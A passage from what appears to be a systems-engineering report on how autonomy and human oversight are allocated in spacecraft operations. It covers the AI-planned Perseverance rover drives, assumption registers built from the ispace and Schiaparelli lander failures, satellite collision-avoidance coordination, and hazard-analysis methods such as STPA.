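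The arrangement changed how often the craft needed approval, so the agency didn't have to fix one degree of autonomy before launch. Controllers using this approach can also restore a hold point if a test goes badly. This is more useful for a ConOps than a fixed level of autonomy, provided the document states what evidence would justify removing or restoring a hold point.

Without such a statement, trust can grow faster than the evidence. If each run has the same chance of failing, ten clean runs in a row are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure rate of about one in four. A short mission can show that a sequence works and reveal its common problems, but it can't show that rare problems are rare enough for controllers to stop watching.

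### The AI-planned drives on Mars

In December 2025 the Perseverance rover made two drives along routes planned by a generative AI model. A radio signal takes about twenty minutes to reach the rover, so nobody can steer it live. Normally, human planners study the terrain, set waypoints (fixed locations where the rover takes up new instructions) usually no more than 100 metres apart, and send the plan.

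According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. Claude, a model made by Anthropic, planned the route from orbital photographs and slope data. It identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples and produced a continuous path with waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the engineers first supplied data and experience from years of driving. Claude then built the path from ten-metre segments, critiqued and revised it, and wrote the commands in the rover's command language.

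Engineers then ran the commands through the simulation they use every day, a virtual replica of the rover, and verified more than 500,000 variables. The rover drivers also reviewed the route and made what Anthropic calls minor changes. Where the path ran along a narrow corridor between sand ripples, they divided the route more precisely because they had photographs taken from the ground that showed the ripples more clearly. Claude had not seen these photographs. The drivers' review was useful here because they had different information, and a second reviewer with only the orbital images might well have approved the original path.

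JPL's description of the route as planned without the input of human route planners is somewhat too strong, given the drivers' changes. On the second drive, the drivers also planned a short first portion of the route, using pictures the rover had taken of the ground ahead. The map that accompanies NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI* shows this portion and marks the "keep-in zones", the only areas where the rover's self-driving software may choose routes.

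Within the zones, the rover's navigation software, AutoNav, chose how to get from one waypoint to the next. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* animates the second drive, with black lines fanning out ahead of the rover to show the paths it was evaluating at each moment. The human planners use the animation to understand why the rover picked one path over another. In the terms of interdependence analysis, they could predict the drive from the simulation and direct it through the plan and the zones, but they could observe it only afterwards.

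Claude proposed most of the route, the drivers checked it using the simulation, and AutoNav chose the path on the ground. Route planning was at about level 5 on the Sheridan and Verplank scale, and steering between waypoints was at about level 7. A single number for the whole drive would be meaningless, and the Defense Science Board had made a similar complaint.

The two successful drives show that the arrangement can work, but they are a small sample. The published accounts come from the laboratory that ran the trial and the company that made the model, and they don't compare Claude's routes with routes that human planners drew for the same ground. The engineers estimate that the method will halve planning time. That would help, because Maimone and colleagues report that 25 people left the rover's robotic operations team over about fifteen months and that the project could replace only 40%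 of them because of budget cuts. Dekker and Woods's point also applies here. The drivers who adjusted the route around the ripples had learned to read terrain by planning routes themselves. If Claude does most of the planning, a ConOps should specify how future reviewers will learn that skill.

NASA doesn't appear to have announced another drive planned this way, but other decisions have since moved to the rover. In February 2026 it corrected its own position after a drive by comparing its pictures with an orbital map. The processor that does this has faulty memory, so the rover runs the calculation more than once and accepts an answer only if two results agree, normally to within 10 centimetres. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) describes an on-board planner that makes scheduling decisions on the spot to waste less time and energy.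 In October the rover broke the record for distance driven on another world, at 45.22 kilometres. *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* (Gough, 2026) credits AutoNav with about 90% of that distance, though the breakdown by mode suggests a lower share.

### Commanding instead of controlling

Some military writers argue on principle that people should set the aims and limits and leave the rest to the machine. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) start from the distinction between command and control in Australian doctrine. A commander holds responsibility, authority and accountability, makes decisions and leads. Control is narrower and means authority over part of what others do in carrying out orders. Many people in the debate about autonomous weapons have called for "meaningful human control", which Hepworth and colleagues define as direct oversight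 by a person who understands what the system is doing and can intervene. They propose replacing it with "meaningful human command", in which a human commander sets the purpose, the acceptable risk and the desired end state, and the machine acts on its own within those bounds.

They give two practical arguments against direct control. An enemy will try to jam the radio link, and a system that depends on constant supervision fails when the link does. Direct control also gives up the speed that the military wanted the machine for. They find it paradoxical to field an autonomous system and then limit it to what a person can control. Devitt, who introduced the term in 2023, used it somewhat differently, borrowing from the directives in which patients state in advance what treatment they would accept. A commander would approve well-bounded actions for a range of scenarios, much as a warship's crew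 can preset rules for the Aegis air-defence system.

The newer proposal relies on mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates the intent and trust them to carry it out. Hepworth and colleagues build on six of its principles and report an earlier assessment of whether each applies to machines. The answer is "no" for mutual trust and "yes and no", depending on the context, for shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative. Only risk acceptance gets a "yes", on the grounds that machines can quantify a risk and choose a course of action. That "yes" is odd because calculating a risk is different from accepting it, which means having to answer for the result.

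### The inspection satellite's allocation table

The inspection satellite operates under a mix of control and command. The controller exercises control when she gives permission at a hold point. For most of the five-hour trip between hold points, nobody is in contact with the satellite, and it follows something closer to a commander's intent, which is to reach 100 metres, stay clear of the target and keep enough fuel to leave. Even if this is called command, a controller who is answerable for the whole trip is answerable for hours in which she can see nothing. The team therefore makes the controller answerable for each permission she gives, and the mission director, who approved the software's rules, answerable for what the software does under them.

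The final approach is the hardest case. If the controller gives permission at the start of a contact, the link drops when the satellite is at 70 metres, and the satellite steers itself for nearly seven more minutes. The team could add a hold point at 75 metres. Each half of the approach would then take eight minutes and twenty seconds and fit inside a contact, leaving a hundred seconds for the controller's checks. If the team decides that a hundred seconds would make the approval a formality and keeps the single leg, the mission director has to accept the minutes without contact in writing.

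Either the software or a controller may order a retreat, and neither may cancel the other's order, because a needless retreat usually wastes fuel and a day's work, while a mistaken approach could destroy two satellites. Only a controller may resume the approach. The software can detect that a reading has returned to normal, but that doesn't explain why it was abnormal.

| Decision | Who has authority | Who is answerable | What the controller must be able to see | What the controller can order |
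|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach: leave a hold point | Controller | Controller | The target's identity and motion, the satellite's fuel and cameras, and the path it will fly | Go or stay |
| Approach: steer after leaving | Software | Mission director | Position and speed during each contact, beside the predicted path | Hold or retreat, while the link lasts |
| Hold | Software or controller | Whoever gave the order, or the mission director if the software stopped by itself | The reason for stopping, any drift, and the fuel in use | Keep holding or retreat |
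| Retreat | Software or controller | Whoever gave the order, or the mission director if the software retreated by itself | What triggered the retreat, and the path away from the target | Retreat, or end the inspection |
| Resume after an unplanned hold or a retreat | Controller only | Controller | The cause of the interruption, and evidence that it has gone | Resume, wait or end the inspection |

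## Writing down what the design takes for granted

A controller who lets the inspection satellite leave a hold point relies on many things she can't check during a ten-minute contact. The target has to stay on its predicted orbit, the drawings of it have to be right, and the next contact has to come on time. These assumptions don't appear in the allocation table. An assumption register lists what the design takes for granted, along with a sign that would show each assumption is false and a named person who watches for that sign.

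### Assumption-based planning

RAND, a non-profit research organisation, developed the method behind such registers around 1990 for the US Army, which was trying to plan its doctrine up to thirty years ahead. Army planners had been extrapolating current trends to a single likely future, which stopped making sense when the Soviet Union collapsed. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) starts instead from the assumptions in the existing plan, which the planners could examine.

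An assumption can be defined as an assertion about some characteristic of the future that underlies an organisation's plans or operations. This definition deliberately does not depend on whether the assertion is true. People will defend some assumptions as facts. For example, a figure for the number of tanks in a foreign army looks like a fact until somebody asks how it was obtained.

A plan contains far too many assumptions to watch, so planners filter them twice. First, they ask whether the plan would have to change significantly if the assumption were false. The Army concept that RAND examined assumed that American troops would fight alongside allies, but the concept worked much the same without allies, so that assumption didn't pass the first filter. The concept also assumed that the Army's long-range weapons would be effective, and it was in serious trouble if they weren't. Dewar's 2002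 book *Assumption-Based Planning*, which has the same title as the report, calls such assumptions "load-bearing". Second, planners ask whether some plausible event could break the assumption within the period the plan covers. If so, the assumption is "vulnerable".

For each assumption that passes both filters, the planner identifies a signpost, a shaping action and a hedging action. A signpost is an event or threshold that shows the assumption is failing. A shaping action helps keep the assumption true, and a hedging action prepares in case it fails anyway. Dewar gives the example of someone planning a dinner date who owns an unreliable car. Taking the car to the garage beforehand is a shaping action, and asking a neighbour whether a second car would be free that evening is a hedging action. Hedging is harder because the planner has to treat the failure as certain and make a new plan on that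 basis.

Unstated assumptions cause the most trouble. The person planning the dinner may never think to ask whether the guest eats seafood. In the Army concept, eight of the 23 assumptions that RAND and the concept's developers agreed on were implicit. Planners can find implicit assumptions by asking, for each choice in the plan, what would have to be true for that choice to be right. They can also show the finished list to an outsider with a note that these are all the load-bearing assumptions they could think of, because people enjoy adding to a list like that.

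The evidence that the method works is mostly anecdotal. Dewar says a typical application turns up one or two important implicit assumptions, and admits that nobody can directly count the surprises it prevents. In late 2000 his team told a manufacturer that its plans seemed to assume the economic boom would continue. The head of planning agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had properly done so.

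### Assumptions as safety indicators

*A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) brought the idea into safety engineering. Leveson, an accident researcher at MIT, proposes monitoring the assumptions engineers relied on when they judged a particular system safe. Companies have long looked instead for general warning signs of an accident, such as a maintenance backlog, with little success.

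Her main example is TCAS, the equipment that warns airline pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. Its designers built it to handle up to 24 aircraft within five nautical miles. They assumed that traffic would reach that density by 1990 and not exceed it for twenty years. This assumption is a good register entry because it includes a measurable limit and a deadline for reviewing it.

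Leveson wants each indicator recorded with the assumption behind it, how and when someone will check it, and what they will do if the assumption has failed. They should decide on the response beforehand, because people under pressure tend to explain warnings away. She also suggests that whoever does the checking may need to be independent of the project's managers. Before the 1984 gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, managers had switched off the refrigeration that kept a dangerous chemical cool. Staff then raised the temperature at which the alarm would sound, so it no longer warned them that the chemical was too warm.

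Leveson would sort assumptions only into those that could fail during the system's life and those that could not. Engineers usually estimate how likely a failure is and drop the unlikely ones early, but she distrusts these estimates for new systems. She cites the lithium-ion batteries on the Boeing 787, for which the assumed rate was one event in 10 million flight hours, but two occurred in the first 52,000.

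Leveson's rule depends partly on a judgement of likelihood, as she more or less concedes, because it allows engineers to ignore a meteorite hitting an aircraft, which is possible but very implausible. But the rule has a practical advantage, because anyone who dismisses an assumption has to argue that it can't plausibly fail, and that argument is harder to fudge than a low probability estimate.

### Where assumptions sit in a safety case

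A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. Its writers start with a main claim, break it into smaller claims and attach test results or analysis to each. Assumptions are the statements they accept without evidence. Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation in the 1990s as a way of drawing these arguments. In a GSN diagram, an assumption is an oval, marked with an A, beside the claim that depends on it.

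Suppose the inspection satellite's team claims that the satellite will never come within 30 metres of its target. They support this with simulations showing that the software keeps to its path, and with tests showing that a separate monitor orders a retreat if the satellite strays. These two pieces of evidence are less independent than they look if both measure the path against the target's *predicted* position, because both then depend on the target staying where predicted. If the target moves, the claim can be false even though every test result remains valid.

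A diagram of the argument makes such shared assumptions easier to see, but monitoring them requires a register, and somebody has to keep the diagram and the register consistent. Leveson describes what can happen otherwise. Engineers had assumed that the O-rings sealing the space shuttle's booster joints would back each other up. Tests disproved this years before *Challenger* was lost in 1986, but nobody corrected the database that NASA consulted for the launch decision.

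### The crater rim

In April 2023 the Japanese company ispace tried to land a spacecraft on the Moon. The lander slowed to less than one metre per second as planned, upright and under control. Its computer estimated its altitude as zero when it was still about 5 kilometres up, and the lander kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel and fell.

ispace (2023) published its analysis a month later. During the descent the computer kept its own running estimate of altitude and compared it with readings from a sensor, a laser rangefinder according to SpaceNews. The two agreed until the lander crossed the rim of a crater, where the ground dropped away by about 3 kilometres and the measured altitude jumped by the same amount. The reading was correct. The software included a filter that rejected any measurement too far from the estimate, so it classed the reading as a sensor fault and from then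 on blocked the sensor's altitude data. (Neither account explains how a 3-kilometre jump became a 5-kilometre error. Presumably the estimate drifted further once nothing was correcting it.)

Ryo Ujiie, the company's chief technology officer, told reporters that the engineers had chosen to have the filter ignore the rangefinder in such a case to protect the lander against a faulty sensor. That choice made sense for the original landing site, Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters, where a sudden jump of 3 kilometres in the rangefinder's reading would almost certainly mean a broken instrument.

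The company then moved the landing site to the inside of Atlas Crater so that it and its customers would benefit more from the mission. Mehta, in *Moon Monday #129*, puts the choice a month before the December 2022 launch, while Quartz puts it "months before". Either way, it came after the critical design review of February 2021, where engineers had settled the design. The company ran many landing simulations, but concluded that they had not adequately represented the terrain along the new route. Draper, an American engineering firm, had developed the software, and ispace took the blame for the requirements it had given Draper.

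The new site violated an assumption in software that nobody had changed. The filter's rule was "if the sensor and the estimate disagree badly, the sensor is wrong", which held only if the ground had no large steps. Changing the destination therefore changed the conditions under which the navigation software could be trusted, although it looked like a decision about customers and science.

### Schiaparelli

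The European Space Agency (ESA) had lost its Schiaparelli test lander on Mars in October 2016 in a similar way. *ExoMars 2016*, the agency's inquiry report (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), traces the loss to a sensor that measured the craft's rotation. When the parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, the craft swung faster than the sensor could measure, and the sensor raised a flag. While the flag was up, the software assumed that the craft was turning at the sensor's maximum rate. The team expected the flag to last 15 milliseconds, but it lasted much longer. By the time it cleared, the software's estimate of the craft's orientation was wrong by about 165 degrees, or nearly upside down.

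The radar then measured the distance to the ground correctly. The software calculated altitude by multiplying that distance by the cosine of the craft's angle from vertical, which is negative for any angle between 90 and 180 degrees. At 165 degrees, a distance of 4 kilometres becomes an altitude of about minus 3.9 kilometres. A consistency check detected a problem, but the designers had planned only for a faulty radar. Since the craft couldn't land without radar, the software accepted the radar data after five seconds and kept combining it with the false angle. Nothing on board checked whether a negative altitude was possible. The craft released its parachute, fired its thrusters for 3 seconds, and then fell from about 3.7 kilometres. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* gives the expected firing time as 30 seconds.

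In both cases, two sources of information disagreed, and the designers had decided in advance which one to suspect. A register entry for each might have looked like this. The wording is invented, but the facts come from the two investigations.

| Lander | Assumption | Sign that it is false | Response | Who watches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ispace | The ground along the route has no step large enough to trigger the altitude filter | Anyone changes the landing site, or a map of the route shows a larger step | Simulate the new route and reset the filter before approving the site | Head of guidance |
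| Schiaparelli | The rotation sensor's overload flag clears within 15 milliseconds | A test of the delivered sensor gives a longer time, or nobody has run the test | Refuse the sensor, or change how the software handles the flag | Engineer who accepts the sensor |

### Would anyone have written the entry in time?

These entries are easy to write in hindsight. A fairer test is whether the information existed before launch and whether the team had any reason to record it without knowing the outcome.

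The ispace entry relies only partly on hindsight. The crater had a rim, and Mehta notes that the simulations used real terrain data. Somebody also had to choose a threshold for the filter, and that choice was an assumption about terrain. The signpost would have been hard to miss, because the company itself changed the site. But picking out this one threshold from the many in a lander's software still takes hindsight.

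Schiaparelli is a harder case. Tolker-Nielsen reports that nobody recorded the overload flag's duration when the team accepted the sensor, or tested the sensor's overload behaviour after delivery. A rule that every important number needs a measurement would have caught this. But the engineers didn't expect the sensor to overload, so they had little reason to ask how long the flag would last. They could more easily have written down the assumption that the craft would never rotate faster than the sensor could measure, but they might well have marked it as safe. Their simulations had produced rotation rates above 150 degrees per second, which they considered comfortably below the limit. NASA's more detailed parachute model showed only after the crash that rates beyond the limit were to be expected.

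The inquiry noted that if the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds, the landing would probably have succeeded, and nobody would have found the other weaknesses. A project that reviews its assumptions only after failures will miss the faulty ones that, by luck, haven't caused a failure yet.

The two losses suggest a rule for choosing entries. Wherever software may discard a measurement or prefer one source to another, the register should state why that choice is right. An error at such a point is especially dangerous because the software discards the evidence that would reveal it. The rule is hindsight for these two landers, but the next project can apply it without knowing which of its filters is faulty.

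A register helps little if it lists only the assumptions that failed in the last accident, as the company's next landing shows. In June 2025 a second ispace lander hit the Moon too fast. SpacePolicyOnline's *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace's Mission 2* (2025) cites company officials as saying that the software fixes from the first mission had worked. But the designers of the first lander had also been right to worry about a faulty rangefinder. ispace (2025) found that the second lander's rangefinder began returning valid measurements too late for the lander to brake. The company ruled out a mounting error and concluded that the instrument had probably deteriorated in flight or had never performed as well as expected.

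The assumption "the rangefinder works" is almost useless because it is too vague to test. A useful entry specifies the height at which the first valid reading must arrive, as well as the speed and the type of surface. The company planned to choose its landing sensors again and expand its testing, at a cost of up to 1.5 billion yen across its next two missions.

### Assumptions about other parties

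Engineers can look up a crater on a map, but assumptions about other operators are harder to check because those operators, whether people or machines, make their own decisions and may change them.

TCAS depends on several such assumptions. According to Leveson, one is that the other aircraft will not make an abrupt manoeuvre that defeats the escape. Another is that pilots will obey TCAS when it contradicts an air traffic controller. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed the controller's instruction to descend instead of their TCAS's instruction to climb. The other crew was also descending, as its own TCAS had instructed. The designers had assumed that airlines would train pilots to put TCAS first. One of the airlines had not done so for a long time, and apparently either nobody was responsible for checking or whoever was responsible wasn't doing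 it. Two controllers were also supposed to be on duty, but at night there had often been only one.

Satellite operators had a milder lesson in September 2019, when ESA's wind-measuring satellite Aeolus was on course to pass close to Starlink 44, one of SpaceX's first internet satellites. *SOS SOS SOS* (EEAS, 2019), from the EU's diplomatic service, gives the sequence of events. The US Air Force warned of the close pass, due on Monday 2 September at 11:02. On Wednesday 28 August ESA contacted the Starlink team, which did not plan to act. By Thursday evening the probability of a collision had passed 1 in 10,000, the level at which ESA moves its satellites. ESA decided on Sunday to manoeuvre, and Aeolus began firing its thrusters at 10:14 on Monday. ESA (2019) described this as the first time it had dodged a satellite from a large constellation.

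ESA assumed that its warnings were reaching someone, and SpaceX assumed that it would hear if the risk rose. The Starlink team gave ESA its answer on the Wednesday, before the risk crossed ESA's threshold. SpaceX blamed a bug in its on-call system, as reported in *European satellite in near collision with SpaceX Starlink craft* (2019). The press treated the episode as a standoff. CTV News' *European Space Agency blinks in game of cosmic chicken* (2019) carried an Associated Press report that SpaceX had said it "wouldn't move", although ESA's own statement in the same report was only that no manoeuvre was planned.

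Aeolus was still reasonably safe, because ESA knew that the other satellite would not move. "It was at least clear who had to react," ESA's Holger Krag said, as quoted by International Business Times. An operator who firmly refuses to move is much easier to plan around than one who might move without saying when or in which direction.

### Why two avoiders can steer into each other

Two satellites trying to avoid each other can both move the same way, like two people who meet in a narrow corridor and step to the same side. Suppose the satellites will pass 50 metres apart in height, and each operator considers this too close. Raising either orbit by 500 metres would solve the problem, but if both satellites climb 500 metres, they are still 50 metres apart and both have used fuel. Both calculations were correct on the assumption that the other satellite would stay on its course.

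Giving both satellites the same software doesn't necessarily help. A rule such as "the higher one climbs and the lower one descends" works only if they agree on which is higher. If the uncertainty in their positions is several hundred metres, each operator's tracking data may show its own satellite as the higher one. If each satellite chose up or down at random, they would choose the same direction half the time. They could manoeuvre again if there were time, but the second attempt could fail in the same way.

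One remedy is for the two sides to exchange plans before they move. TCAS units do this by radio, so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. After the Aeolus manoeuvre, ESA called for similar coordination in orbit, with "machine generated, coordinated and conflict-free manoeuvre decisions" (*ESA spacecraft dodges large constellation*, SpaceDaily). A simpler remedy is to settle in advance which side moves.

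In March 2021, NASA and SpaceX agreed on which spacecraft would move when a Starlink satellite may come too close to a NASA spacecraft. The Starlink satellite moves out of the way, and the NASA spacecraft holds its course so that the two don't manoeuvre into each other. Each party can then plan around what the other has committed to do instead of guessing.

A rule that one side always moves also assumes that this side can move and knows that it must. Leveson notes that controllers of the same process can fail by issuing conflicting commands, or by each assuming that the other is dealing with the problem. The rule protects against the first failure but not the second, which a bug in an on-call system could cause. The register therefore needs a deadline by which the moving side confirms its manoeuvre, and an agreed rule for what the other side does if no confirmation comes. Without that agreed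 rule, a nervous operator on the other side may move at the last minute, just as the late manoeuvre begins.

Operators can no longer settle each case by email. SpaceX told the US communications regulator that its Starlink satellites had made 144,404 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to the end of May 2025, or nearly 800 a day. Rules have come more slowly. In June 2025 the European Commission proposed a space law that would require operators to use a collision-avoidance service. That October a NASA official said that China's space agency had contacted NASA about a possible collision for the first time, and had suggested that NASA's satellite hold still while the Chinese one moved. NASA's agreement with SpaceX also has NASA's satellites hold still while SpaceX's move, but the Chinese case was a voluntary arrangement for a single encounter, so an operator can't record it in a register as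 a rule.

### Five entries for the inspection satellite

The inspection satellite deliberately approaches another satellite, so most of its load-bearing assumptions concern other parties or its knowledge of them. The last column of the table gives job titles, but a real register would name people.

| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action | Who watches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target will not manoeuvre, either on command or through its own avoidance software | Its position differs from the prediction by more than 5 metres, or its owner announces a manoeuvre | Get the owner's written agreement to disable its thrusters during the inspection | The software retreats at once along a path chosen beforehand | Flight dynamics lead |
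| The drawings of the target are accurate | Pictures from 1 kilometre show a part that is missing from the drawings or in a different place | Ask the owner for photographs of the finished satellite | Controllers widen the 30-metre limit or cancel the inspection | Imaging lead |
| The rangefinder and the cameras will not both give a wrong distance | They differ by more than 2 metres, or either shows a change too fast to be real | Test both against a full-size model in strong glare | The software discards neither reading, acts on the shorter distance and retreats | Navigation lead |
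| Each contact lasts 10 minutes and comes once per orbit | A contact is short or missing | Reserve time at a second ground station | The satellite waits at its hold point, and retreats if the next contact also fails | Ground station manager |
| Operators of passing satellites know where the inspection satellite will be | A collision warning names an active satellite whose operator hasn't replied within six hours | Publish the planned path and agree which side will move | The mission director postpones the approach | Mission director |

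The first entry is the most awkward. The agency may be inspecting the target because it has gone silent, in which case the owner can't disable anything, but the target may still be able to fire its thrusters. The shaping action is then useless, and only the hedge is left. If the target starts drifting towards the inspection satellite at 0.1 metres per second while the satellite is circling at 50 metres, the gap shrinks to 30 metres in 200 seconds. A controller is unlikely to be in contact, so the software has to monitor this signpost itself, and the 5-metre figure has to go into the operating envelope as well as the register.

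The retreat path needs thought for the same reason. If the target's avoidance software is still working, it may react to the approaching satellite just as the satellite backs away. The team should ask the owner which way the target would dodge and choose a retreat path that avoids that direction.

Other entries depend on decisions that people make on the ground. The agency could replace the rangefinder with a cheaper model, or choose a target with longer solar panels, without anyone changing the satellite's software, just as nobody changed it for the crater. Each entry should therefore list the kinds of change that reopen it, and whoever approves such a change should need the watcher's signature first.

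### The objection that no list is complete

An obvious objection to listing assumptions is that the satellite will be lost because of one nobody thought of. Dewar and colleagues accept that planners can't know when they have found every assumption. They expect the list to improve through repeated rounds, which suits an army that revises its doctrine every few years better than a spacecraft that may get only one landing.

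A long register can also do harm. The space shuttle programme was collecting 600 measurements a month before it lost *Columbia* in 2003, and Leveson notes that none of them helped to predict the loss. People who see hundreds of entries marked "no change" may assume that someone is managing the risks. Leveson's analysis of a new safety organisation at NASA identified 250 risks, though she says most needed only a one-off precaution, not continual checking. At a drinking-water plant, a related method identified 43 warning signs, 37 of which the staff had not been using, and managers judged 14 important enough to adopt. This doesn't show that the plant became safer, but it suggests that a structured search finds things experienced people have missed, and that someone then has to discard most of them.

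Some protections work without anyone knowing which assumption has failed. Tolker-Nielsen recommends several for future Mars landers, based on physical limits. An altitude can't be negative, it can't fall from 3.7 kilometres to below zero in one second, and a craft descending to land can't accelerate downwards faster than gravity would pull it. A check of this kind would have flagged Schiaparelli's error whether it came from the rotation sensor, the radar or a mistake in the arithmetic. The software would still have needed a way to continue after the error was flagged, and the inquiry believed the craft had enough working equipment left to attempt a landing.

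For the inspection satellite, the equivalent is a rule to retreat whenever its distance from the target is shrinking and no approach is under way. The rule would cover a moving target, a leaking thruster, a wrong command from the ground, and causes that nobody has entered in the register. It still relies on the satellite being able to measure the distance, so that assumption needs its own entry.

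## Finding the unhappy paths

An assumption register contains only the assumptions somebody thought to write down. Engineers have several methods for finding more, ranging from an afternoon spent walking through the happy path to an analysis that takes a small team months. The quick methods find a lot, but they tend to miss accidents in which every part works as intended.

### What else could happen at each step

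Many software engineers describe a system through "use cases", which Ivar Jacobson introduced in the 1980s. A use case lists the steps by which someone reaches a goal when everything goes well. The writer adds *extensions* below these steps, one for each way a step could branch, and follows each extension until it rejoins the main sequence or ends.

In step 3 of the inspection satellite's happy path, a controller looks at pictures from the 1-kilometre hold point and permits the approach. Its extensions might begin like this:

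- **3a.** The contact doesn't come. The satellite waits, and retreats if the next contact also fails.
- **3b.** The pictures show the wrong satellite. The controller orders a retreat and the inspection ends.
- **3c.** The pictures are too dark to judge. The satellite takes them again in sunlight.
- **3d.** The controller gives permission, but the link drops before it arrives. The satellite keeps waiting while the controller believes it has left.

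Extension 3d is the most worrying because it leaves the person and the machine with conflicting information. The satellite could confirm that it has received the permission, but if the link drops during the confirmation, the controller will believe the satellite is still waiting when it has already left. Extension 3d therefore needs its own extension to cover a lost confirmation.

Around 2000, two Norwegian researchers, Guttorm Sindre and Andreas Opdahl, adapted the format to hostile actors. In a *misuse case*, the writer lists the steps of someone whose goal is to do harm. Suppose a rival who doesn't want anyone to photograph the target jams the radio link for two contacts in a row. The satellite retreats, as 3a requires. The agency might accept this, but it should know that anyone with a jammer can send its satellite away.

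These methods need few resources, and users can take part without training. But people consider one step at a time, so they easily overlook problems that arise when two sensible steps written on different days interact.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Engineers have more formal methods for equipment that breaks. In a failure-mode table, which the US military has used since the late 1940s, each row names a part, a way it can fail, and what the failure does to the rest of the system. A fault tree, which Bell Laboratories devised in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile, starts from the event to avoid, such as "the satellite hits its target", and works down to possible causes. The analyst joins causes with "and" if the event requires all of them, and with "or" if one is enough. If the cameras and the rangefinder each fail in one inspection out of 100, and a collision requires both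 failures, the analyst multiplies the two probabilities to get one in 10,000. This is valid only if the failures are independent, which they aren't if glare can blind both instruments.

Some accidents happen without any component failing. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander. Sensors in the landing legs were meant to signal touchdown so that the software could shut off the engines, but they also produced brief false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these signals, but the software requirements did not mention them. The software treated them as a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the ground.

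Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, describes a US Navy pilot who followed a test plan by aiming at the aircraft in front and trying to fire a dummy missile. An antenna stood between the dummy and its target. The software had a feature, apparently unknown to anyone involved, that selected a better-placed missile in such cases, and it fired a live one instead.

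A failure-mode table has no row for either event, since the legs, the missiles and the software all worked as specified. A fault tree can include such events, for example in a box that reads "software mistakes leg vibration for a landing". But *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment* (Pereira, Lee and Howard, 2006) argues that the method doesn't help the analyst decide which boxes to draw, so the result depends on the analyst's experience. That seems a fair description, though most of this criticism comes from people who favour the alternative.

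### STPA, one step at a time

The alternative is Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which an accident is treated as a problem of control. Either a controller (a person, program or organisation) gave a command that was wrong for the situation, or a correct command didn't take effect. Leveson and Thomas explain the method using an airliner's automatic brakes.

**Losses and hazards.** The analysts first agree with the stakeholders on the losses to prevent, such as deaths, a wrecked aircraft or a failed mission. They then list the hazards, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. One example is an aircraft on the ground coming too close to other objects. Brake failure is a possible cause of this hazard, not a hazard itself, and analysts who start from causes tend to overlook some of them. Leveson and Thomas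 recommend listing no more than seven to ten hazards. The analysts then restate each hazard as a safety constraint, such as "the aircraft must keep its distance from other objects on the ground".

The next step is to draw the **control structure**, a diagram of who controls what. Commands run downwards and feedback runs upwards, with the flight crew above the brake computer and the brake computer above the brakes. Each controller also has a *process model*, which is its internal picture, accurate or not, of the thing it controls. Drawing the diagram can be enough to expose a controller that has to make decisions without the information it needs, or two controllers that can give conflicting orders.

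**Unsafe control actions.** The analysts then take each command and look for situations in which it would lead to a hazard. There are four kinds:

- The controller doesn't give the command when it is needed. The computer doesn't brake after landing.
- The controller gives it when it does harm. The computer brakes during take-off.
- The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order. The computer brakes several seconds after touchdown.
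- The command stops too soon or lasts too long. The computer releases the brakes while the aircraft is still going fast.

Each entry has to name the situation, because braking is safe in some situations and unsafe in others. Leveson and Thomas call the four categories "provably complete", meaning that any unsafe command will fit one of them. A team can still fail to think of the situation that makes a command unsafe.

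**Loss scenarios.** Finally, the analysts ask why a controller would behave that way. It may have broken, its decision rules may be wrong, another controller may have given it an unsafe order, or its model of the system's state may be wrong. Checking for this last cause is often the most fruitful. For example, tyres on a wet runway can skim over the water without turning properly. The sensors correctly report slow wheels, but the brake computer might register the aircraft as still in the air and not brake. Analysts also look for correct commands that get lost or delayed on the way. To cover hostile actors, they also ask at each point whether an adversary could fake, block or alter the signal.

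In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) analyses a crash like the Mars Polar Lander's. The unsafe command was to switch off the thrusters in the air, the false belief was that the craft had landed, and the misleading feedback was a touchdown signal caused by vibrating legs. This analysis is easy in hindsight, but a team that knew nothing about the legs could still have asked, years before launch, when it would be dangerous to switch off the engines.

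The last step, building scenarios, depends most on the people doing it. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, offers a more formal method, partly to help newcomers who may get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps. *STPA Primer*, an earlier teaching text, warns against simply ticking off a list of things that can go wrong in a control loop, because people then stop looking for anything else.

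### Analysing a ConOps before any design exists

STPA works best when engineers already know a fair amount about the design, which they usually don't when they write a ConOps. Fleming and Leveson (2015), in *Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts*, cite a 1984 estimate that 70 to 80% of the decisions affecting safety are made at this early stage. The estimate is old and rough, but few engineers would dispute that revising a ConOps costs less than modifying a spacecraft.

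In their method, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), the analyst reads the ConOps passage by passage and identifies the main actor in each. The analyst decides whether that actor gives commands, carries them out, is the thing being controlled, or reports on that thing's state, and records the answers in a control diagram like the one in STPA. The analyst then checks the finished diagram for safety duties that nobody has or that conflict with another goal, control loops with a missing piece, and controllers that might contradict each other.

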